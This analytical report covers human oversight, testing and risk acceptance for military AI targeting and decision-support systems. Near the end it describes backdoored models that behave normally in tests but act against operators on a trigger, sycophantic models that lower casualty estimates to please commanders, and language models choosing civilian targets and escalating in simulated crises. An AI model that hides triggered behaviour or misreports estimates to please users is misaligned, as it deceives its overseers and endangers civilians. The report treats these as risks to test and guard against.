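Reviewers may also rush when their caseload doesn't require it. One Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender, a system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza, described spending 20 seconds on each target as "a stamp of approval". Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* reproduces this testimony, which the officer gave to the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine. The officer handled dozens of targets a day, but 60 reviews at that speed take only 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of the day, workload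 doesn't explain why the reviews were so short.

*What is Human in Judgment?* says early reports that Lavender operators had only seconds to decide are probably incorrect. It attributes the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If that is right, giving reviewers more time would have changed little unless commanders had also raised the standard of evidence.

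Carefully reviewing each target also does not limit how many are attacked. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, about 180 times as many. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. A staff that reviews one target at a time could correctly approve all 18,250 a year without anyone asking whether the campaign needs so much destruction. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument, and it is an open question whether forces without AI would show more restraint.

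### When approval comes too late

Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a person who joins the process only at its end may be "ornamental". Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University similarly argue in *Synthesized Command & Control*, a 2026 Breaking Defense opinion essay, that algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritized targets by the time software requests approval for a strike.

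For example, planning software might send the only available drone to watch a fuel depot and direct the nearest aircraft there. An hour later, the commander has to approve or reject an attack on the depot. The commander would rather have watched a bridge that the enemy is about to cross, but the drone and the aircraft are now too far away for that to be an option, even if the commander rejects the attack.

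Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI moves sensing, targeting and parts of judgement deeper into the system. Human review therefore has to start earlier. In the example, having the commander approve where the drone goes would help more than requiring a second signature for the strike.

### Why a second check may add little

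If two reviewers each miss 10% of the errors they receive and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%, because the second catches 90% of what the first overlooks. Out of 1,000 mistaken nominations, 10 would get through. If both reviewers always overlook the same errors, they still miss 10% together, and 100 would get through.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

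p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 10% of errors (p = 0.1) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5% of errors. Adding the second reviewer roughly halves the number of missed errors, whereas adding an independent one would reduce it by nine-tenths.

Adding reviewers does not help catch errors caused by a fault that none of them can see. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors, and half of those misses come from out-of-date entries in a shared database, the kind of fault that the preliminary US assessment found behind the Minab strike. Two reviewers would then miss about 5.3% of all errors, and three would miss about 5.0%. A hundred would still miss 5%, because they would all be reading the same out-of-date entries.

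Working with an AI tool can also make people's judgement less independent. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three civilian experiments in which people classified images or other stimuli with help from a biased AI. In the third, those who had used the AI made just as many errors after the researchers took it away as they had with it. The bias also spread to evenly ambiguous cases. An analyst who has used a faulty vehicle detector for a year may therefore repeat its mistakes with the detector switched off. A force that wants an independent second opinion needs some analysts who regularly practise on images without the detector.

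### Do soldiers defer to the machine?

Automation bias leads people to make *errors of commission*, when they follow a machine's bad advice, and *errors of omission*, when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

Human reviewers might plausibly defer to AI systems for two reasons. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes the human mind as a "cognitive miser" that saves effort where it can. It also discusses "moral buffering", in which people rely on a machine partly to protect themselves from guilt if the decision turns out badly. However, recent experiments with military participants have found less deference than these explanations suggest.

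*What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under on the same task. The members of the public did it in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI algorithm or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers.

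In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as AI knowledge and practice scores.

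The cadets also changed their answers more often when their adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when testing was said to be still under way (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it can mislead people if the label is wrong. In this experiment, the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others.

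The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the public's 45.1%, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 44.4% is hard to interpret because it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and changed nothing would then count as rejecting good advice. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which implies roughly 520 easier rounds with advice, and the paper's comparison covers 516.

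The lower rate of automation bias is better supported, but West Point's training may not have caused it. The cadets were volunteers, and in practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public. The researchers adjusted for this, but they could not randomly assign people to attend a military academy. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, which matter a great deal when software selects what reviewers see.

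The public sample came from an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, Horowitz and Kahn, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. When an AI gave advice, people with the least AI background had an estimated chance of about 20% of changing their answer, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them more confident in AI before it makes them better at spotting its mistakes. But the data are from 2022, before most people had used a modern chatbot, and they compare different people rather than following anyone through a course.

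#### Evidence from Israel and Australia

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study, tested people on something closer to real targeting. Its two experiments used a detailed replica of a military AI decision-support system and involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in security expert Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

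This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. But it measures willingness to approve, not accuracy. If participants trusted human officers too much, the AI may have received the more appropriate level of scrutiny. Closing the gap is therefore an improvement only if people approve more of the right strikes. Survey participants also don't face hundreds of cases at the end of a long shift. Shereshevsky himself calls this a single study with clear limitations.

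An Australian experiment found that AI advice made little difference either way. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), officer cadets watched 20-second video clips while acting as gunners at a remote weapon. In each clip, an unknown person approached friendly troops carrying either a gun or something harmless, such as a camera, and the cadets decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those an AI vision system would produce.

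The labels had no statistically significant effect on the 81 cadets' decisions. The object the person carried mattered much more. In one series of clips, cadets were considerably more likely to make the wrong decision, in this case shooting someone who posed no threat, when the person held a camera. A correct label did not measurably reduce such mistakes. However, Dobos and colleagues point out that the cadets knew the labels might be wrong and could see the objects for themselves. The experiment was also small enough to miss a moderate effect.

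People often defer to a machine when they can't check the evidence. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, 135 participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, not much better than guessing.

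Participants who gave in to the robot had been less confident at the start, averaging 49 on a 100-point scale, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. The task did not imitate real military procedures, but a headquarters reviewer who sees only a summary of an intercepted call is closer to Holbrook's participants than to an Australian cadet watching a man with a camera. The experiments suggest that people defer most when they are unsure and cannot look at the evidence again.

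Officers' survey answers also suggest some caution about AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more for strategic decisions if its purpose was non-lethal, if people kept some control and if there was international oversight. These answers are useful for designing policy, but they don't show how an officer would respond to an urgent alert.

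Excessive distrust of machines can also kill people. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Training that only teaches people to doubt machines could make such errors more common.

### Comparing the remedies

Because review fails for several reasons, a headquarters needs a combination of remedies. They differ in cost, and each can become a formality.

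| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | Main cost | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent sources | Shared faulty data | Another sensor or analyst | Both sources repeat the same original report |
| A staff role charged with dissent | Deference and narrowed options | An experienced officer's time | Everyone learns to ignore routine objections |
| Visible uncertainty | Deference | Testing to keep the figures accurate | A score stays on screen in conditions where nobody tested it |
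| Forced delay for grave decisions | Too little time | Some targets escape | Nobody uses the time to look again |
| Sampling of approved cases | Errors that recur unnoticed | A separate review team | The team finds the error after the strike |
| Limits written in beforehand | Too little time and late approval | Careful work before the operation | The situation is one that nobody foresaw |

*Independent sources* can help most with shared faulty data. Ideally, a second analyst should start from the raw evidence. Recording a first judgement before seeing the AI's answer is not enough by itself. Holbrook's participants all committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. When the two answers conflict, the analyst needs to be able to recheck the video or request a new one. The staff must also trace where each report came from, because a drone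 image and an agent's report may both have led analysts to the same old database entry.

A *dissenting officer* has a duty to argue against a proposal, so a junior analyst with doubts doesn't have to volunteer to do it. The officer should see the evidence before the staff settles on a plan, and should have the authority to ask for options that the software left out. An officer who objects to everything will soon have little influence. A headquarters could track how often objections led to a change, and whether the change was right. Software may also help. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes REASON, a US intelligence research programme to develop tools that challenge analysts' conclusions. Such a tool would be a weak check if it ran on the same underlying model that wrote the assessment.

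*Visible uncertainty* gives reviewers a reason to stop at doubtful cases. But a confidence score is known to be accurate only for the conditions in which the model was tested. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which might do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The screen should therefore show when a case falls outside the tested conditions, how old the evidence is, and where it came from. Even a well-tested score cannot resolve what Pfaff calls mysteries, such as an enemy commander's next move.

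Explanations of AI recommendations have a mixed record. A National Intelligence University monograph (2023) found that experienced professionals performed cognitive tasks more accurately when an AI gave more explainable recommendations, though self-described experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. But a review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* warns that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take too much effort to understand. The most effective designs get people to verify the output themselves, so an explanation that links to the original video is more useful than a fluent paragraph explaining the model's confidence.

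*Forced delay* makes sense when a mistake would be grave and waiting would do little harm. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes "epistemic friction", features that deliberately interrupt easy agreement. These include a "reflection machine", which prompts operators to examine their reasoning, and "defeaters", information that undermines the reason for a conclusion. When an officer reviews a suspected command post, for example, the screen might show the question "What would explain the radio traffic if the building were a civilian telephone exchange?" An officer who has to answer that question will probably use a ten-minute delay better than one who just watches a countdown.

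Spending less time on simple cases can also recover much of the review time lost to higher volume. If 4,000 of the 5,000 daily cases are simple ones, such as routes for supply trucks, and take two minutes each, the 21 reviewers still have about 22 minutes for each of the other 1,000, fairly close to the original half-hour. The savings depend on sorting the cases correctly, so a person should approve the sorting rules, and any reviewer should be able to move a case into the slower group. If too many grave cases remain, the headquarters should limit how many it accepts each day instead of shortening the reviews.

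*Sampling* is a way to check the reviewers themselves. Suppose that 2% of approvals are wrong and a separate team thoroughly rechecks 50 a day, chosen at random. The chance that a day's sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A week's 350 cases would contain seven errors on average, enough for the team to see that something is wrong and perhaps what the errors have in common. At 30 minutes per case, the rechecks would take 25 hours of staff time a day.

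A team that checks 50 out of 1,000 approvals will not stop most individual mistakes, even if it checks them before the strike. The sample mainly helps the team estimate the error rate and shows reviewers that someone may recheck their work. Approvals don't include missed targets or rejected alternatives, so the team should also sample the cases the software discarded.

### Limits written in before the operation

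Annett and Giordano want to reduce the system's dependence on last-minute approval. *Losing the Loop* (2026), their paper published by the National Defense University, describes five levels of autonomy, from software that organises data for a human decision-maker to systems that act on their own across complex environments. As autonomy increases, people exercise their judgement less at the moment of action and more in design and policy. Annett and Giordano think passive oversight and unclear responsibility are more dangerous than autonomy itself.

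The form of human involvement should match the software's role. When software only makes recommendations, people should actively question its output. When it carries out limited tasks under supervision, passive monitoring is not enough, and the organisation should schedule points at which a person intervenes and enforce regular reviews. When it chooses and carries out actions within a defined mission, people have to build in limits and lines of responsibility beforehand. Commanders could lower the level of autonomy when the risk is high.

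Annett and Giordano call their model Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. *Losing the Loop* gives three practical mechanisms: mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, transparent outputs, and auditable decision logs. The logs would help an investigator reconstruct what a reviewer saw. The checkpoints would protect the commander's choices if placed early enough, for example before software moves aircraft towards a new area.

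The Breaking Defense essay puts more emphasis on building the commander's intent into the software. It treats an AI agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), a little like the mix of low and high notes in a piece of music. The low frequencies are things that should change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits. The high frequencies are quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part, and the result is the system's actual behaviour, S(f). If the weighting works like an ordinary filter, then:

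S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

For example, an agent that routes supply convoys might have fixed instructions to stay away from a border and keep one road clear for ambulances, and quick reactions that include detours around traffic. The weighting would preserve the fixed instructions no matter how often the detours changed. In a city full of refugees, the commander could also weaken the quick reactions so that convoys did not suddenly turn into crowded streets.

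The proposal's mathematics is still mostly an analogy. Weakening an agent's reactions to 20% might make sense for how sharply a vehicle turns, but a force cannot carry out 20% of a missile strike. Somebody has to convert the weighting into a rule for when to fire, and the essay does not explain how. It also uses S(f) for the system's realised behaviour in the text but for "supervisory constraints" in its diagram's caption. Annett and Giordano's group is working on using fuzzy logic, which allows conditions to be partly true, to represent degrees of control. Annett and Giordano report no experiment comparing SYNTHComm with ordinary review.

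The formula is weaker than the practical idea behind it. A commander with a day to prepare can decide which areas are off limits more carefully than a reviewer with six minutes per case, and a rule in the software still applies when the reviewer is tired. But the two versions are in some tension, because the essay criticises processes that halt to request human input, while *Losing the Loop*, published a month earlier, requires checkpoints that do so. A reasonable combination would have the software enforce ordinary limits continuously and stop for human input only in grave or unfamiliar cases.

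The main objection is that nobody can foresee every situation. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper for NATO's command and control centre of expertise, warns that systems that act automatically once every component signals green can become risky when events fall outside their preset parameters. Jon Lindsay, a researcher at Georgia Tech, argues that the hard problems in AI are about judgement and data, and that in war these become problems of strategy and uncertainty. More detailed rules would not remove these problems.

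A rule against strikes within 300 metres of any listed hospital can fail in two ways that a longer list would not fix. Doctors might have moved into an unlisted warehouse last night, and the rule would allow an attack that it should prevent. Or a listed hospital might have closed a year ago, and the rule would now protect a launcher there that is about to fire on a town.

The first problem is a reason to let preset limits block a strike but never approve one. A person would still have to look at the warehouse, and might notice the ambulances outside. To address the second problem, a named commander needs the authority to override the limit, and a log should record the reason. If overrides become common, either the list is out of date or commanders are treating the limit as advice.

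The software also has to detect unfamiliar cases, which is difficult because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong classification of an object that was not in its training data. Probasco and colleagues warn that operators cannot always tell when a model's performance has deteriorated. The sample should therefore include some cases that the software classed as routine. If the review team finds a clinic among the buildings classed as warehouses, the staff should send every similar building for full review until someone has corrected the rule.

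## How acceptable risk is set, tested and monitored

Even a well-designed review misses some errors, so an armed force has to decide how much remaining risk it will accept, who may accept it and what evidence that person needs. For ordinary equipment, US military engineers grade each hazard by severity and likelihood, then take the worst ones to a senior official. This established method is harder to apply to AI because error rates are often unknown, a single fault can affect thousands of decisions, and the model may change every month.

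### How the US military grades risk

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* (2012) sets out the method. Engineers first list *hazards*, conditions that could lead to unintended death, injury or damage. They put each hazard into one of four severity categories. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could leave someone partially disabled for life, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal mishap could make someone miss a day of work, and a negligible one would do less harm than that.

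Next, the engineers estimate probability. "Frequent" means the mishap is likely to happen often in the life of an item, and "improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million. The two grades together give the level of risk.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
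| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

For example, if a truck's brakes occasionally fail on steep hills and a failure could kill the crew, the risk is high. If engineers fit a better valve and failures become remote, the risk falls to serious. A sixth level of probability, "eliminated", applies only to hazards that no longer exist, so training and warnings cannot move a hazard to that level.

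The standard also ranks designing a hazard out as the best remedy, followed by reducing it through design changes, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and finally using procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. By that ranking, requiring an analyst to check every AI nomination is among the weakest protections, and software that cannot nominate a site inside a no-strike area is a stronger one.

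The Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), requires more senior officials to accept higher risks. The programme manager may accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk goes to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the acquisition executive of the service or agency. The official must accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must agree first, and the standard requires that representative to be a peer of the official. A programme manager with a deadline therefore cannot accept a serious or high risk alone. In November 2025, Hegseth announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace program executive officers, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

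The 2012 text was mostly about protecting the military's own people and property, although it also covered the public. DOD added civilian harm in September 2023, as Hales reported in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023). Programmes should now treat reducing civilian harm as a possible source of design requirements, such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. Hales lists no new severity categories among the changes, so the death of one farmer and the destruction of a full school both still count as "catastrophic".

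### Where the method fits AI badly

The method works better for machinery than for decisions. If a missile hits the building the commander chose, no part of the missile has malfunctioned, even if an AI system wrongly identified the building as a rocket store.

Probability is also harder to estimate for software. Engineers can predict brake failures from the history of thousands of similar brakes, but software has no such history. MIL-STD-882E says that estimating how often a single software function will fail is "difficult at best". It therefore grades software separately, combining the severity of a possible mishap with the degree of control the software has. This grade determines how thoroughly the programme must examine the software.

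This grading matters for a tool that nominates targets, because a mistake could kill someone. If the programme classes the tool as merely "influential", meaning it informs an operator's decisions, engineers must analyse its requirements and architecture and run in-depth safety tests. Any unfinished work counts as a medium risk, which the programme manager may accept. If the programme classes the tool as autonomous, engineers must also analyse its design and code, and unfinished work counts as a high risk. Claiming that "a human decides" can therefore reduce the testing required and lower the rank of the person who may accept unfinished work. The standard has a middle category for software backed by several independent safeguards, but reviewers who all read the tool's own summary are not independent.

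Analysing the code reveals less about a neural network than about ordinary software, because most of the network's behaviour comes from numbers set during training. Testing therefore has to provide the evidence, and showing that serious errors are rare takes many cases. If a model makes no serious errors in *n* independent test cases, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred cases without a serious error support a claim that the rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim that it is below one in a million, the usual threshold for "improbable", takes about three million.

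Even a very large test supports the claim only for conditions like those tested. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) finds a related weakness in DOD's *technology readiness levels*, a nine-step scale for the maturity of new equipment. A model can reach level 7, which requires a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

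Average error rates can also hide large shared failures. Two systems might each handle 1,000 recommendations a day and average 10 errors. The first makes its errors independently, so it makes more than 20 on fewer than one day in 500. The second works perfectly for 99 days, then gets all 1,000 wrong on the hundredth because the enemy has changed its camouflage or someone has loaded an old map. A risk matrix may give both systems the same grade because their average error rates are the same and errors by either can kill. But a staff that can correct 20 errors a day cannot correct 1,000, and other headquarters cannot help if they use the same model.

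Finally, what the official approved may change. A briefing published by NDIA, a US defence-industry association, describes a risk acceptance as valid for a given configuration and environment. A tank may keep its configuration for years, but a headquarters that receives a new language model every month has a new configuration each time. The environment also changes when a front line moves from desert into orchards, even if the software stays the same.

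### Why a limit per decision does not limit total harm

An acceptable error rate does not tell a force how often it may use the system. If 1% of recommendations contain a serious error and people act on all of them, 1,000 recommendations lead to about 10 errors and 13,000 lead to about 130:

expected errors = number of decisions × error rate

The 13,000 decisions come from the Iran campaign, but the 1% error rate is an illustration, not an estimate for that campaign. To keep the total at 10 errors across 13,000 decisions, the rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. Halving the 1% rate to 0.5% would be a real technical achievement but would still leave 65 errors.

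A more accurate system can therefore do more harm in total. Suppose a staff without AI can make only 1,000 strike decisions and gets 2% of them seriously wrong, for a total of 20 serious errors. With AI, it halves its error rate but makes 13,000 decisions, so it makes 130 serious errors. The extra 12,000 strikes may well have destroyed launchers that would otherwise have killed people, but the lower error rate alone can't settle whether the larger campaign was worth the harm it caused.

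One remedy is to limit total errors as well. If a commander set the limit at 20 expected serious errors over a campaign, a staff with a 1% error rate could act on 2,000 recommendations. It would then have to improve the system, slow down or ask a higher authority to raise the limit. If tests showed only that the rate was below 2%, the staff should plan for 2% and stop at 1,000. Staying within the limit would not make any individual strike lawful. A unit near its limit would also have a reason to overlook mistakes, so someone outside the unit should count them.

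### Why nuclear use has a categorical rule

Governments rule out letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons, rather than setting an acceptable error rate for it. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

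A risk matrix would be of little help in judging the risk of nuclear war, because its worst category starts at a single death and so would also include a fatal accident. The probability of nuclear war would have to be extraordinarily low, and no test could demonstrate that. Three million simulated crises would show only how a model behaves in simulations, and there is no record of real nuclear exchanges to check the results against. A force can also correct a targeting system after its first mistakes, but it may not survive a mistake that starts a nuclear war.

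The rule also has relatively minor drawbacks. Missile defense requires speed, but a country with submarines that can survive a first strike does not have to retaliate within minutes. An adversary can also understand "a person decides" more easily than a promise about error rates, although it cannot readily verify either.

The rule has the same weakness as other forms of human control. A president may decide freely but rely on a false warning that AI has filtered or summarised. The US commitment covers actions critical to "informing" the decision, which helps, but people still have to decide which parts of the warning system are critical.

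US policy on this has also changed. Guidance issued with a 2024 national security memorandum prohibited uses of AI that would remove the human from these actions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum and its guidance, and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons. Congress had separately declared, in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

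### Assurance over the life of a system

For other uses, a force needs evidence that a system is fit for a stated purpose, and it must keep that evidence up to date. It first has to define the use precisely. "Target recognition" is too broad to test. With a definition such as "finding rocket launchers in daytime video of open desert, for analysts who can replay the video", testers know which cases to collect, and users know when they are using the system in ways the evidence doesn't cover.

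Testers should then examine the model both alone and with the people who will use it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, in which typical users try a system in realistic conditions. A detector that finds 95% of launchers in the laboratory may do much worse in a headquarters where analysts get an alert every ten seconds. Testers can plant false detections among the real ones and count how many the analysts catch.

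Browne and Bailey propose five requirements for a system to meet before armed forces deploy it. The system should behave in line with commanders' intentions and the rules of engagement, and tests should justify confidence in its performance. Its data should suit the mission, its users should have the right training and procedures, and someone should be responsible for managing it throughout its life. A system must meet the minimum on all five, so a high accuracy score cannot make up for untrained operators. They acknowledge that testing for unintended behaviour will not catch every failure and that thorough testing slows deployment.

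Passing a test is weaker evidence if someone has tampered with the model. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns of models that behave normally in testing and act against their operators when a specific trigger appears. Such a model might ignore any vehicle with a certain pattern painted on its roof. Random test cases would almost never include the pattern, so testers also need to know who trained the model and on what data.

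Once the evidence is good enough, a named official can approve the system with limits. An approval might allow the desert detector to produce up to 200 nominations a day until 1 March or the next update, whichever comes first. Software can enforce some of these limits, for example by switching off the detector when the drone leaves the approved area.

During operations, a log should record the model's version, its inputs and outputs, what the user saw, what the user decided and what happened afterwards. Without the version, investigators may not be able to tell whether mistakes came from an update or a change in the weather.

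Teams can also use logs to watch for drift, but detecting it takes time. Suppose a team rechecks 50 approved cases a day and the error rate rises from 1% to 3%. Over a week, the team would expect to find three or four errors at the old rate and ten or eleven at the new one. If it raises an alarm at eight or more errors, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of normal weeks and will catch the change in the first week about 82% of the time. In that week, a staff that approves 1,000 cases a day will make about 210 errors, 140 more than at the old rate.

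Changes in the inputs can give an earlier warning, because nobody has to work out the right answers first. If the share of images containing trees jumps from 5% to 40% overnight, the model's owner can restrict the detector before it makes many mistakes. For AI agents, *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measuring how much control people still have over them while they operate.

After any update, testers should repeat the original cases and add new ones based on recent failures. The new version may score better on average but do worse on the cases that matter most to a unit, so a better average is not enough to justify the update. Keeping the previous version available would let staff go back to it quickly.

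The force also needs to decide in advance what would justify suspending the system. The owner should be able to suspend it on reasonable suspicion, because proof may take days. Restarting it should require evidence and a second signature. If stopping were harder than restarting, a busy headquarters would tend to keep running a system it had doubts about.

Balis and O'Neill's idea of "continuing trustworthiness" links these steps. It is based on airworthiness rules, which require operators to inspect aircraft at set intervals, record defects and carry out the repairs that the authorities order. The authorities can also ground every aircraft of a type. The US Air Force uses MIL-STD-882E for this work, and the USAF Airworthiness Office's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* applies to programmes that operate or modify aircraft as well as those that design them.

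Applied to AI, the idea would make approval expire unless someone renewed it. But AI can fail less predictably than aircraft. Metal fatigues at a fairly predictable rate, so inspectors know roughly when to look for cracks, whereas a detector can fail overnight because an enemy has covered its launchers with nets. An armed force should therefore recheck its AI whenever conditions change, as well as at regular intervals.

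### How language models behave in simulated crises

A general-purpose language model has no single use to define and test. One way to learn about its behaviour is to have it make a country's decisions in a simulated crisis and record what, if anything, it attacks.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 such simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models acted as opposing countries over several turns, in simulations covering three regions of the world. Drinkall counted how often the models targeted civilian objects and *dual-use* ones, which serve both civilians and the military. He also gave the models' actions a simulated casualty value to compare how much civilian harm each model tolerated.

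All three models chose civilian targets, breaching the legal principle of distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. Breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, almost four times Gemini 2.5's 0.90. Llama 3.1's mean casualty value was also higher, at 28.4 compared with 17.6.

The models became more tolerant of harm as the crises went on. The mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Asking each model a single question would have missed this change, so testers who want to know how a planning assistant behaves on the fifth day of a crisis should simulate at least five days.

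These results do not give the error rate of any military system. Drinkall tested off-the-shelf models without military adaptation, and no officer reviewed their choices. All three models are now well behind the best available. The headline figures compare the models only with one another, so they do not show whether officers in the same scenarios would have chosen fewer civilian targets. Still, the differences between the models are large enough to support Drinkall's conclusion that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. A headquarters that replaces one model with another should therefore treat the change as a new decision about risk, even if both write equally good summaries.

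Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that leading models showed a pronounced bias towards escalation in simulated nuclear crises when time was short. They recommend testing decision-support systems in realistic simulated "military ranges", including situations with time pressure and a danger of escalation.

Their memo also describes *sycophancy*, in which a model gives operators the answers they want. For example, it might lower its estimate of civilian casualties because a higher one would complicate the mission. Testers could check for this by giving a model the same evidence twice, telling it once that the commander is eager to strike and once that the commander is reluctant. The casualty estimate should be the same both times.

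### Speed and testing in US policy

DOD is trying to shorten the time between a model's release and its military use. In a January strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange deliveries so that DOD can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. DOD must treat this ability as a primary criterion when it buys models. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

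The board could use that power to waive much of the system described above, including DOD's instruction on who accepts each level of risk and the department's AI testing manual, because both are policy. It cannot waive operational testing for major weapon programmes, which federal law requires. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board, and the same office published the guidebook on testing AI during development, so one official is responsible for both good testing and removing obstacles to speed.

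Hegseth argues that testers tend to overlook the risks of delay. The strategy argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Forces that use old models may lose to an enemy with better ones, and the older models have faults too. In a speech reproduced in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that DOD now treats barriers in areas such as testing as operational risks.

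Delay can do serious harm. If the current detector misses 10 launchers in every 100 and a new one would miss only two, waiting lets eight more escape for every 100 that appear. Some of those launchers may fire on a city. However, this argument depends on knowing that the new detector misses only two and does not mistake more farm vehicles for launchers, which only testing can establish. The general claim that slowness is riskier may hold for a tool that summarises supply reports but not for one that nominates buildings for attack.

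Programmes can meet a 30-day target without skipping tests. If testers already have thousands of cases with known answers, they can run a new model on them in hours. Tests with a working staff take longer, so a unit could use the new model for routine paperwork in the meantime and keep the old version for targeting. The strategy's target does not distinguish between these uses. The strategy also orders officials to measure deployment speed, usage and mission effects, and to base future funding mainly on the last two. It does not name error rates as a measure, so programmes have more reason to show that people use a system than to find out how often it is wrong.

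#### The June 2026 memorandum

Five months later, President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security called for faster adoption and added new duties to test. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". It also requires them to ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to prevent suppliers from making material changes without the government's knowledge and approval. Testers would then at least know when they need to retest a system.

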